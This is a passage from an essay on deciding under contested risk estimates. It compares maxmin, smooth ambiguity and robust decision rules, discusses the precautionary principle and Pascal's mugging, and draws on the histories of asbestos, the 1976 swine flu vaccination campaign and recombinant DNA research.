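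A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as those in top journals. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. If each of these has a 99 percent chance of being good enough, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has a 97 percent chance of being good enough. Simple mistakes are common even when lives depend on the answer. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1 to 2 percent of doses are wrong, and NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

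The weak point is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument fails. Retractions show how often arguments fail, but not how often the feared event then happens. A bridge can be safe even if an engineer made a mistake in the proof of its safety. If the reader had put this chance at one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would have been only two in a billion.

The dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows the formula's uses and limits. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of a chain of reasoning, so nobody should adopt the figure as a credence, but the right credence may still be too low to worry about.

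Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk at almost zero, allowing for flaws in the report should raise the estimate, because the risk has hardly any room to be lower. When a model puts the risk high, the same allowance lowers the estimate. If an argument gives a disaster a 90 percent chance, but the argument has only a 50 percent chance of being sound and the risk is 2 percent if it is unsound, the overall risk is 46 percent.

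Some doubt will always remain, but a second, independent argument can greatly reduce it. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. In the example above, that would bring the total risk back down to about two in a billion. The arguments have to be independent, though, and two calculations that rely on the same theory are not.

### Rules that use the whole range

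Some economists think that a person facing ambiguity shouldn't reduce the range to one number. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes a rule for someone who keeps a set of probabilities instead. She finds each option's lowest expected value across the set and chooses the option whose lowest value is best. In the running example, doing nothing has an expected loss of 8 units at worst, compared with 5 for the measure, so she should act.

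Gilboa and Schmeidler show that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses this way. The most distinctive condition is that someone who likes two options equally must like a mixture of them at least as much. For example, someone indifferent between betting $100 on red and on black from the unknown urn should be at least as happy with a ticket that pays $50 whichever color is drawn, since the ticket removes the ambiguity.

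Maxmin uses the worst probability regardless of how plausible it is. Ellsberg had already suggested averaging an option's best-estimate value and its worst-case value, with more weight on the best estimate the more confident the person is in it. If the official uses the midpoint as her best estimate, she should act unless she gives it more than about 76 percent of the weight.

A more flexible rule comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The decision maker gives each probability a weight, as in averaging. But before she averages the expected values, she puts each one through a function φ that makes bad results count for more than their size:

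Value of an option = average over the probabilities of φ(expected value on that probability)

One version of the function is φ(x) = −(1/α) × e^(−αx), where α measures how much she dislikes ambiguity. With equal weights on 0.1 and 8 percent, doing nothing is then as bad for her as a certain loss of:

(1/α) × ln(½ × e^(0.1α) + ½ × e^(8α))

If α is close to zero, the most she should pay for the measure is about 4.05 units, the same as the ordinary average. This rises to 4.8 when α is 0.1 and to 5.5 when α is 0.2, so she should pay 5 units in the second case but not in the first. As α grows without limit, the figure approaches 8, the maxmin value.

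This rule has the advantage of separating what people believe from how cautious they are. Klibanoff and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the paper that when one person uses maxmin with a wider range than another, we can't tell whether she knows less or is more cautious. The drawback of the smooth rule is that its user has to supply weights for the models, which she found hard to do in the first place.

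So far the measure's cost has been certain. Now suppose it could be anything from 2 to 12 units. The table gives the loss each rule assigns to each option, with equal weights on the two ends of each range. A lower loss is better.

| Rule | Do nothing | Measure costing 5 | Measure costing 2 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 4.05 | 5 | 7 |
| Half midpoint, half worst case | 6.0 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Smooth, α = 0.1 | 4.8 | 5 | 8.2 |
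| Smooth, α = 0.2 | 5.5 | 5 | 9.2 |
| Maxmin | 8 | 5 | 12 |

Maxmin now favors doing nothing, because the measure's worst case is 12 and the worst case without it is 8. The rise in the cost's midpoint from 5 to 7 is part of the reason. But a range of 1 to 9, whose midpoint is still 5, would also reverse the choice, because its worst case of 9 is more than 8.

Maxmin favors precaution only when the precaution's own effects are well enough understood, although people sometimes treat it as a formal version of the precautionary principle. Ellsberg noticed that his compromise rule similarly steers people towards familiar policies, whose risks they think they know, and away from new ones. He added that their confidence in the familiar policy may be mistaken.

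### Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

Hill keeps the idea of a range but lets its width depend on the decision. A person has several ranges, one inside another. She might be fairly confident that the chance of the harm is between 2 and 4 percent, and very confident only that it is between 0.1 and 8. Hill compares this to a scientific community with an inner circle of leading scientists, a larger group that includes all full professors, and so on. A claim accepted by everyone in the largest group deserves more confidence than one accepted only by the inner circle. The higher the stakes, the more confidence she needs in a belief before using it in the decision, so an important decision calls for a wider range.

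Suppose one measure costs $5,000 and prevents a loss of $100,000, while another costs $5 billion and prevents a loss of $100 billion. The threshold for acting is 5 percent in both cases, so someone who has a single credence and counts only expected losses must make the same choice in both. Someone who combines Hill's approach with maxmin could use the narrow range, where the highest probability is 4 percent, for the small decision and the wide range, where it is 8 percent, for the large one. She would then pay for the large measure but not the small one.

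Under this approach, scientists can report how confident they are in each range, and officials can decide how much confidence the stakes require. If a measure's cost is also in doubt, higher stakes widen the range for the cost too, so the result may or may not favor action.

### Looking for a robust plan

Another approach is to look for an option that works tolerably well across the range of probabilities. In Bradley's account, an action is robust if its expected benefit meets a required minimum on every probability in the set. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a practical method called robust decision making, which doesn't require analysts to agree on probabilities before they start. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which it fails. They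 then revise the plan or compare it with others that fail in different conditions.

Suppose the official wants to keep the expected loss to 6 units or less, whichever figures are right. A measure that costs exactly 5 meets this goal. If the cost could be as high as 12, neither the measure nor doing nothing meets it. She might then look for a smaller measure, perhaps one that costs 1 to 2 units and prevents half of the loss. Its expected loss is at most 2 + 0.08 × 50 = 6, which meets the goal. It is also better than doing nothing, both at the midpoint (about 3.5 against 4.05) and under maxmin (6 against 8).

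In a case like this, a new option is more useful than further argument about which rule is correct. But such an option doesn't always exist, and choosing the goal takes judgment. If the official had set the limit at 9 units, doing nothing would have met it too.

### Turning down a sure gain

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that all this talk of ranges is a mistake. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have precise credences, because ranges give no sensible guidance about what to do. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow spans 10 to 80 percent, and she knows she is about to receive two offers in quick succession:

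- **Bet A:** she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a precise credence in rain will take at least one, because A is attractive if that credence is below 60 percent and B is attractive if it is above 40. But if the bettor may act on any figure in her range, she may refuse A because the chance of rain might be 80 percent, and then refuse B because it might be 10. She would then lose no money but miss a guaranteed $5.

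She could avoid this by always using the midpoint of her range. Elga objects that this makes the range pointless. If the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 45 percent, it is odd to insist that she bet as if she had that credence.

Elga first thought that the argument also defeated maxmin, but concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that it doesn't if the person looks ahead. She can foresee that if she accepts bet A, she will want bet B too, and the two together guarantee her $5. She can also foresee that if she refuses A, she will refuse B. So she accepts both. But Elga notes that maxmin can require people to pay to avoid relevant information.

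For example, suppose you hold a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and someone has also drawn a ball from the unknown urn. Under maxmin the ticket is worth $50. A friend who has seen both results offers to tell you only whether they "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the chance of heads is the same as the chance of red, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If they don't match, it is the same as the chance of black, which is just as uncertain. Either way the worst-case chance of heads is zero, so you would then sell the ticket for $1. If you foresee this and expect someone to offer you $1, under maxmin you should pay your friend to keep quiet. This is a serious fault in a rule for contested risk models, where people usually have good reason to gather more evidence.

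Others think Elga's standard is too strict. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that he assumes too much and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of choices. The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose view Lennertz develops, holds that a person must act on one precise figure at a time. The person may later change to another figure without new evidence, as people do when they have second thoughts about a hard question, but Moss adds that people can't usually switch quickly enough to refuse both of Elga's bets.

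Elga is right that refusing both bets is a mistake, but people without precise credences can avoid it by considering related choices together. A town might refuse to build a levee because floods may be rare, and then refuse to allow houses on the land it would have protected because floods may be common. If the town considered both decisions together, it might see that building the levee and the houses was better than building neither, however often the river floods. Even if rational people must have precise credences, as Elga concludes, that would not settle disputes between experts, because he allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different precise credences.

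### Which models belong in the range

Any decision rule that uses a set of probabilities requires choosing the set first, and Bradley observes that theorists have given surprisingly little attention to how large it should be. Historical records aren't enough to determine its size for hurricanes. The standard database of storms that have hit the Atlantic coast of the United States has only about 300 entries, a third of them major hurricanes, and the climate is moving outside the conditions in which those storms formed.

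This affects worst-case rules most. If someone adds a model that puts the chance of the harm at 15 percent, the worst case of doing nothing rises from 8 units to 15, and maxmin favors even the measure with a possible loss of 12. If a critic then adds a forecast that the measure might cause a loss of 20, maxmin favors doing nothing again. Anyone who can add a model to the list can therefore control the decision, however implausible the model is.

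The smooth rule is less fragile because it gives an implausible model little weight. If the 15 percent model gets a weight of 2 percent and α is 0.2, the loss assigned to doing nothing rises only from 5.5 to 6.0. Confidence rankings help similarly. *Catastrophe Models and Insurance Decision Making under Ambiguity* proposes that an insurer grade sets of probabilities by confidence, then choose among them using an index of its own cautiousness. A far-fetched model would count only in decisions that call for the widest set.

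Bradley notes that theorists haven't settled whether the size of the set should reflect the evidence or the decision maker's attitude. It seems reasonable to use the evidence to rank the models and the stakes to decide how far down the ranking to go. People can still disagree about the ranking, but it is harder to manipulate if they agree on it before they know which decision it will support.

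## Precaution and its record

Officials who act against an unproved harm usually cite the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. They seldom appeal to maxmin or the smooth rule. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the principle took shape in the 1970s, when German scientists and policymakers were trying to find out why forests were dying. Versions of it now appear in at least fourteen international documents, but their requirements differ.

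### What the principle might mean

The mildest version of the precautionary principle appears in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it only bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

This rules out a common bad argument but requires very little. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a polluter who takes no precautions still complies, as long as he doesn't give uncertainty as his reason. The term "cost-effective" also doesn't settle the hard question, because whether a measure is cost-effective depends on how likely the harm is, and people usually disagree about that.

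A stronger version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity, not on the public. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists endorsed this version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. Proponents would have to show safety to a set standard, much as drug companies already do before they may sell a new medicine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says it is a common misconception that they would have to prove an activity could never do harm, a test no activity could pass.

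Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends this version because it pushes firms to study their products before anyone gets hurt, which is its best feature. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, a firm may do better by not studying it. But someone still has to set the standard of proof. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of damage and would otherwise bring $10 million in benefits. Its expected damage is only $10,000, but a standard that required 99.5 percent certainty that it was harmless would block it.

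Other writers take the principle to mean that worst cases come first, which is roughly what maxmin requires. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tests this idea on a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate to the water might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink there. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, others that the lake will recover by itself, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake is a loss of 12 units and the harm to animals a loss of 5, the possible losses are:

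| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The worst result of adding iron is 17 and the worst result of doing nothing is 12, so maxmin favors doing nothing. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary answer. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one in the same column. Adding iron falls short by at most 5 units and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule favors adding iron. Chisholm and Clarke defend it as the better reading of precaution and like that it counts missed benefits.

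Neither rule takes into account how likely the iron is to work. The threshold formula from earlier does, and it favors adding iron if that chance is above 5 ÷ 12, or about 42 percent. People who have some idea of the chance would be wrong to ignore it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a more moderate basis for caution, in which people give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds, but needn't consider only the worst one.

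### Gardiner's core and Steel's three parts

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save the worst-case version by limiting it. He borrowed from John Rawls, who had used a similar rule in his theory of justice. In the encyclopedia's account, Gardiner would let people choose the option with the best worst case only when four conditions hold:

- They can't know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
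- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have outcomes they can't accept.
- The threats are realistic.

The 1978 ban on CFC sprays meets most of these conditions. Nobody could reliably estimate the probability of serious ozone loss, people could easily live without spray deodorant, the possible harm was grave, and the chemistry was credible. But the ban did not guarantee an acceptable minimum, because other uses of CFCs continued.

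Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. In his stricter wording, the precaution must be sure to avert the catastrophe at minimal cost. Almost any sensible decision rule would then recommend it, so people can't use the core case to choose a rule for when the precaution is expensive or may fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticizes Gardiner on different grounds, arguing that the various habits of careful navigators match our intuitions about precaution better than his single rule does.

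Steel's account has three parts. The first is a general requirement that excludes any decision rule that treats scientific uncertainty as a reason to do nothing about a serious threat. Under that requirement is a formula with blanks: if a given level of evidence supports a given kind of harm, take a given precaution. The third part, proportionality, governs how people fill in the blanks, using tests of consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the same filled-in formula does not also recommend against it. Efficiency favors the least costly of the consistent precautions.

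To apply the precautionary principle, officials first choose a safety target, then look for the weakest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. The rule "ban anything that might possibly cause irreversible harm" fails because the ban itself might possibly cause such harm. A stricter standard is "replace anything that some scientific evidence links to irreversible harm". In the 1970s, this would have supported replacing CFCs in sprays, provided that no comparable evidence counted against the substitutes. Many manufacturers switched to hydrocarbon gases, which burn easily, but a household fire hazard is a much smaller harm than a damaged ozone layer.

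### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because in the cases that matter every choice creates some risk to health or the environment. A principle that forbids creating such risks therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. He thinks people miss this because they look at one danger at a time, feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry most about hazards that come easily to mind.

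Nuclear power is a standard example, because avoiding its risks can mean accepting those of fossil fuels. The critic John Graham argues that precaution helped stop the building of new American reactors after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and so left the country more dependent on fossil fuels, against which people now invoke precaution too. His account oversimplifies the history, since orders for reactors had begun to fall sharply before the accident, largely for financial reasons.

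Gardiner's conditions avoid the contradiction by limiting when the rule applies. If giving up nuclear power might also lead to an unacceptable outcome, the cautious option doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, so the rule doesn't apply. This is a fair defense of the rule's logic, but much of Sunstein's practical point remains, because hard decisions usually involve serious risks on both sides.

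Under Steel's consistency test, officials who want to replace reactors because of evidence of serious harm can't choose coal, because there is also strong evidence that coal causes serious harm. They have to look for another source of power or use less. If there is such evidence against every option, they can raise the level of harm that triggers the rule until some option passes. But then they are comparing how bad the harms are and how good the evidence is, which is close to comparing expected losses. The test is a useful check on one-sided thinking, but officials may still have to make that comparison.

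Neil Manson objects to a version of the precautionary principle on which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. In Turner and Hartzell's summary, he compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring endless suffering. For all anyone knows, there could also be a God who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe in some way that nobody can rule out.

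Gardiner and Steel can both answer Manson. Gardiner considers only realistic threats, and Steel's consistency test excludes a standard of mere possibility because that standard would always count against the same measures it supports. The difficulty is then deciding which threats are realistic. Turner and Hartzell warn that if officials demand too much evidence before they count something as a threat, the principle will no longer apply to the uncertain cases it was made for. The threshold for action varies with the cost of the measure, so no single standard for "realistic" will work in every case.

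### Pascal's mugging

Expected value has its own version of Manson's problem. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named it Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a well-known version in 2009. Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill 10¹⁸ people in another universe. If $10 is worth one-millionth as much as saving a life, you should pay whenever your credence in his story is above:

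0.000001 ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁻²⁴

Hardly anyone could claim a credence lower than that. If you do, the stranger can easily add more zeros to the number of victims without giving you any new evidence. Almost everyone thinks you should keep your money, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

One reply is to ignore very small probabilities, perhaps anything below one in a million. This deals with the stranger, but small risks add up. If 100,000 factories each have a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a deadly leak, every owner could ignore the danger, although the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent. A regulator could apply the cutoff to the factories' combined risk, but would then need a rule for which risks to combine. The cutoff also treats nearly equal risks very differently. If a disaster would kill a billion people, a 1 in 900,000 chance of it counts as about 1,100 expected deaths,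 while a 1 in 1.1 million chance counts as none.

Another reply is that bigger claims deserve more skepticism. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that, because very few people in any population can each decide the fate of a vast number of others, the chance that you are one of them should shrink as that number grows. If your credence falls in proportion, the stranger can't make the claim more persuasive by naming a larger number.

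Such a skeptic, however, can hardly learn that she was wrong. If she starts with a credence of 10⁻¹⁸ and then sees evidence that is a billion times more likely if the claim is true, by Bayes's rule her credence is still only about one in a billion. Yudkowsky himself raised this objection. It has less force for ordinary public decisions, because plenty of evidence shows that some officials make choices that affect millions of people.

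One could also apply Manson's argument here and say that the possibilities cancel out, since paying the stranger might cause the massacre just as easily as refusing. This is reasonable when there is no evidence either way, but with 10¹⁸ lives supposedly at stake, the two probabilities would have to be almost exactly equal to cancel out.

None of these replies is fully satisfactory. A rough cutoff for claims with no evidence behind them seems the least bad policy, as long as people apply it to the danger as a whole and drop it when evidence arrives.

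A risk claim is a Pascal's mugging when the credence needed to justify action is far smaller than anyone could estimate, and the case for acting gets stronger simply because someone describes a larger harm. Critics sometimes mistakenly apply the label to any warning of a huge disaster. The demand to shut down the Large Hadron Collider came close to fitting this definition once physicists had given good independent reasons to think the collider safe, because the remaining case rested on multiplying a tiny doubt by the loss of all life on Earth.

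A credence of a few percent was enough to justify the ban on CFC sprays, and laboratory chemistry supported at least that much, so the warning about CFCs was not a Pascal's mugging. A low probability doesn't make a claim a mugging if people have measured it. In 1976 American health officials suspended a vaccination campaign after doctors counted cases of a rare nerve disease in roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of the people vaccinated.

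### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

The case for precaution rests more on a series of preventable disasters than on philosophy. Asbestos is one of the worst. Mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from the fireproof mineral.

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers' lungs. Under a microscope, the particles were sharp and jagged like glass. A year later the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in his room when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble over dust. The inquiry didn't list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that nobody checked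 the story of the nine deaths. A French inspector's 1906 report of some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work also had little effect.

British officials reviewed the dangers of asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence for further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough evidence to refuse cover to asbestos workers. In 1930, a government study of 363 British workers found the lung disease asbestosis in a quarter of them, and in 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more. Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust the next year, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and had led to only two prosecutions by 1968.

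In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress his study, but it was published. Five years later doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer. All but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease. Britain's ban on all forms of asbestos took effect in 1999.

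Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after a person first breathes the dust, and this delay made it easy to keep hoping. Whenever doctors established how harmful the old conditions had been, companies could reply that their factories were much cleaner now, and nobody could test for decades whether the cleaner factories still caused disease. Visitors also took healthy old workers as proof that the work was safe, although Deane had warned in 1898 that such people were only the survivors.

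In 1906 a total ban would have been hard to defend, because asbestos protected people from fire and the evidence of harm came from a few reports. But ventilation and a proper survey of death records would have cost little compared with what was at risk. The failure to do more is a good example of demanding too much evidence for a modest measure.

By 1965 most experts no longer disputed the danger, so much of the later delay was a failure by governments to act on accepted evidence. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate, from a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared some 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. On these figures, most of the Dutch victims fell ill because of that delay, and a rule about contested models would not have helped them.

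### How the cases were chosen

Asbestos is one of fourteen cases in the European Environment Agency's 2001 study, which also covers benzene, pollution of the Great Lakes and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In each case, people had treated something harmful as harmless. Several contributors had taken part in the events they described. Morris Greenberg, for instance, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. Their involvement gave them detailed knowledge, and perhaps also strong views about who was to blame.

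The agency picked well-known hazards whose effects people now understand. This is a sensible way to study how institutions ignore warnings, but not how often warnings are correct. The agency could have found fourteen disasters with early warnings whether people had issued 20 warnings in total or 2,000. It also looked for examples of needless precaution and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but none was sound enough to include.

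Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, took up the question for the agency's second volume in 2013. They collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions: regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose it. They sorted the cases as follows:

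| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution would have created risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

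The other three confirmed cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on treating food with radiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than officials had feared. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced.

The study does show that critics had used many bad examples, including ozone depletion and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. But the 88 cases are the ones critics chose to complain about. Like the fourteen disasters, they aren't a fair sample of regulation, so four out of 88 isn't the rate at which precaution goes wrong.

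The definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because showing that something is harmless takes far more work than leaving the question open. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer in people. If half of the 32 unsettled cases were harmless, and regulators had acted in all of them, there would be 20 false alarms and 44 real risks. Some classifications are also debatable. Hansen and Tickner count the flavoring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally regard it as safe in normal amounts.

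A real risk can also provoke an excessive response, and a scare can do harm even when regulators don't act on it. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after a small 1998 study linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the table lists the episode as a case in which regulators never acted.

### The swine flu campaign

Acting on what turns out to be a false alarm is not necessarily a bad decision. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new kind of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain experts knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

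A rough calculation supports him. The flu pandemic of 1968 cost the United States about $3.9 billion, and the one in 1957 about $7 billion. If the vaccine had been fully effective, spending $135 million would have been worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 3.5 percent for one like that of 1968, or 2 percent for one like that of 1957. If the vaccine had prevented only half the loss, the thresholds would have been about 7 and 4 percent. Many experts would have put the chance at least that high.

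The swine flu pandemic that US officials feared in 1976 never came. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign in December, after 107 reports of the nerve disease Guillain-Barré syndrome, six of them fatal. Lawsuits and settlements then cost the government about as much as the vaccination program had.

The calculation's weak point was that it treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one measure. A member of the advisory committee had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others thought that distribution would then take too long, a fair concern because the 1957 outbreak had arrived before most of the vaccine reached anyone. But the committee never properly discussed the idea in its meeting. Two studies had also suggested that the virus was mild. In one, researchers in England gave it to six volunteers,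 and only four developed even minor symptoms. Officials were at fault for giving so little attention to storing the vaccine, which was a cheaper precaution.

### Costs and benefits that nobody counts

People who fell ill after a vaccination could sue, so their losses are on record. When regulators keep a useful product off the market, the people it would have helped usually never find out. Food irradiation is a partial exception, because the US Department of Agriculture estimated that its benefits would exceed its costs by more than two to one, and that irradiating just 10 percent of poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could prevent many of the same infections. They are right, but people kept falling ill while farms and factories failed to improve their hygiene. Nobody has a comparable estimate for products that companies abandoned early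 because they expected a ban.

When a precaution prevents a disaster, the record can look the same as if there had never been a danger. In the early 1970s the United States banned the use of meat from sheep and goats with scrapie, a brain disease, in human food and animal feed. The European Environment Agency thinks the ban may have helped the country avoid mad cow disease, but nobody can know what would have happened without it.

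A fairer test would take every serious warning from a given year, including those since forgotten, and track what happened after each one. It would record the losses from acting as well as from not acting. Neither of the agency's studies does this, so they can't show whether governments are generally too cautious or not cautious enough.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to the early 1980s

Biologists in the 1970s stopped some of their own research because of a danger nobody had observed. Early in the decade they had learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published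 a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead under safeguards matched to its estimated risk, and that a few of the most dangerous experiments should wait. For the riskier work, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these recommendations into detailed rules in 1976.

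The institutes relaxed the rules in late 1978, and several more times after that, as evidence came in. Specialists on gut infections concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ by accident. Scientists also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

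The restraint made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to work in a facility secure enough to meet the rules. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated their samples. A rival group at the company Genentech used synthetic DNA, which was less strictly regulated, and got bacteria to make human insulin that same year. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the episode as a mistake.

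The danger from recombinant DNA seems to have been much smaller than the signers of the 1974 letter feared. But they couldn't have known that at the time, and the pause on the experiments they listed lasted less than a year for most of the work. It also helped that a fairly small group of scientists controlled the research, they could test the feared effects safely in sealed rooms, and the National Institutes of Health could change the rules without a new law. None of this was true of asbestos, and people had been breathing the dust for decades before anyone could measure what a given level of it did to them.

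## Waiting as a choice with its own costs

Most calls to wait for more research would postpone the protective measure and let the activity continue. British officials did this when they reviewed the dangers of asbestos in 1912. Biologists in 1974 also waited for better evidence, but they paused some of their experiments in the meantime because of the suspected danger. Postponing a protective measure can save the cost of one that turns out to be unnecessary, but some of the harm may happen, or become unavoidable, before the evidence arrives.

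### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1967 the British mathematician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a similar argument in 1931.

Suppose that a person has to choose an act A without knowing which of several hypotheses H is true. Write u(A, H) for the value of the act if that hypothesis is true. If she decides at once, the best she can expect is:

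Deciding now = max over A of [sum over H of P(H) × u(A, H)]

If she first makes an observation with several possible results E, she can choose the best act for each result:

Looking first = sum over E of P(E) × {max over A of [sum over H of P(H | E) × u(A, H)]}

Choosing after seeing free evidence can't have a lower expected value than choosing now. Whatever the decision-maker observes, she can still choose the act she would have chosen anyway, and she will switch only if another act now looks better. If Dr. Jill could learn from a free test which of drugs B and C was the cure, the expected value of her choice would rise from 80 units to 100. A test of her patient's eyesight would leave her prescribing drug A, so the expected value would stay at 80.

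The theorem assumes that the person has precise credences, maximizes expected value and expects to revise her credences by Bayes's rule. Someone who follows maxmin may pay to avoid information, as Elga noted. Good also assumed that she becomes certain of what she has observed, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence. The observation also has to be free, and the same acts have to be available afterwards with the same results.

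Evidence that takes years to arrive usually violates the last two assumptions. Research costs money, though often little compared with what is at stake. The bigger problem is that waiting leaves worse options. A factory owner who read the 1930 study of asbestos workers could install better ventilation, but he couldn't undo the exposure of workers who had already breathed the dust for twenty years. Good's theorem therefore strongly supports starting research early, but it gives no reason to postpone protection until the research is finished.

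### What late action can still prevent

Suppose an official has a credence of 10 percent that a harm will cause a loss of 100 units. A measure that costs 5 units would prevent all of it if she acts now. Her credence is above the 5 percent threshold, so acting now is better than never acting. But suppose that perfect evidence will arrive in ten years, and that the measure will still cost 5 units then but prevent only a share d of the loss. The expected costs are:

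Acting now: 5

Waiting: 0.10 × (5 + (1 − d) × 100)

If she waits, she has a 90 percent chance of learning that the danger isn't real and paying nothing. Otherwise she pays for the measure and also suffers any loss it can no longer prevent. If late action works as well as early action, d is 1 and the expected cost of waiting is 0.5 units. If late action prevents half the loss, the expected cost is 5.5 units. Waiting is the better choice only if d is above 0.55.

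That figure depends heavily on her credence:

| Credence now | Share of the loss that late action must prevent for waiting to win |
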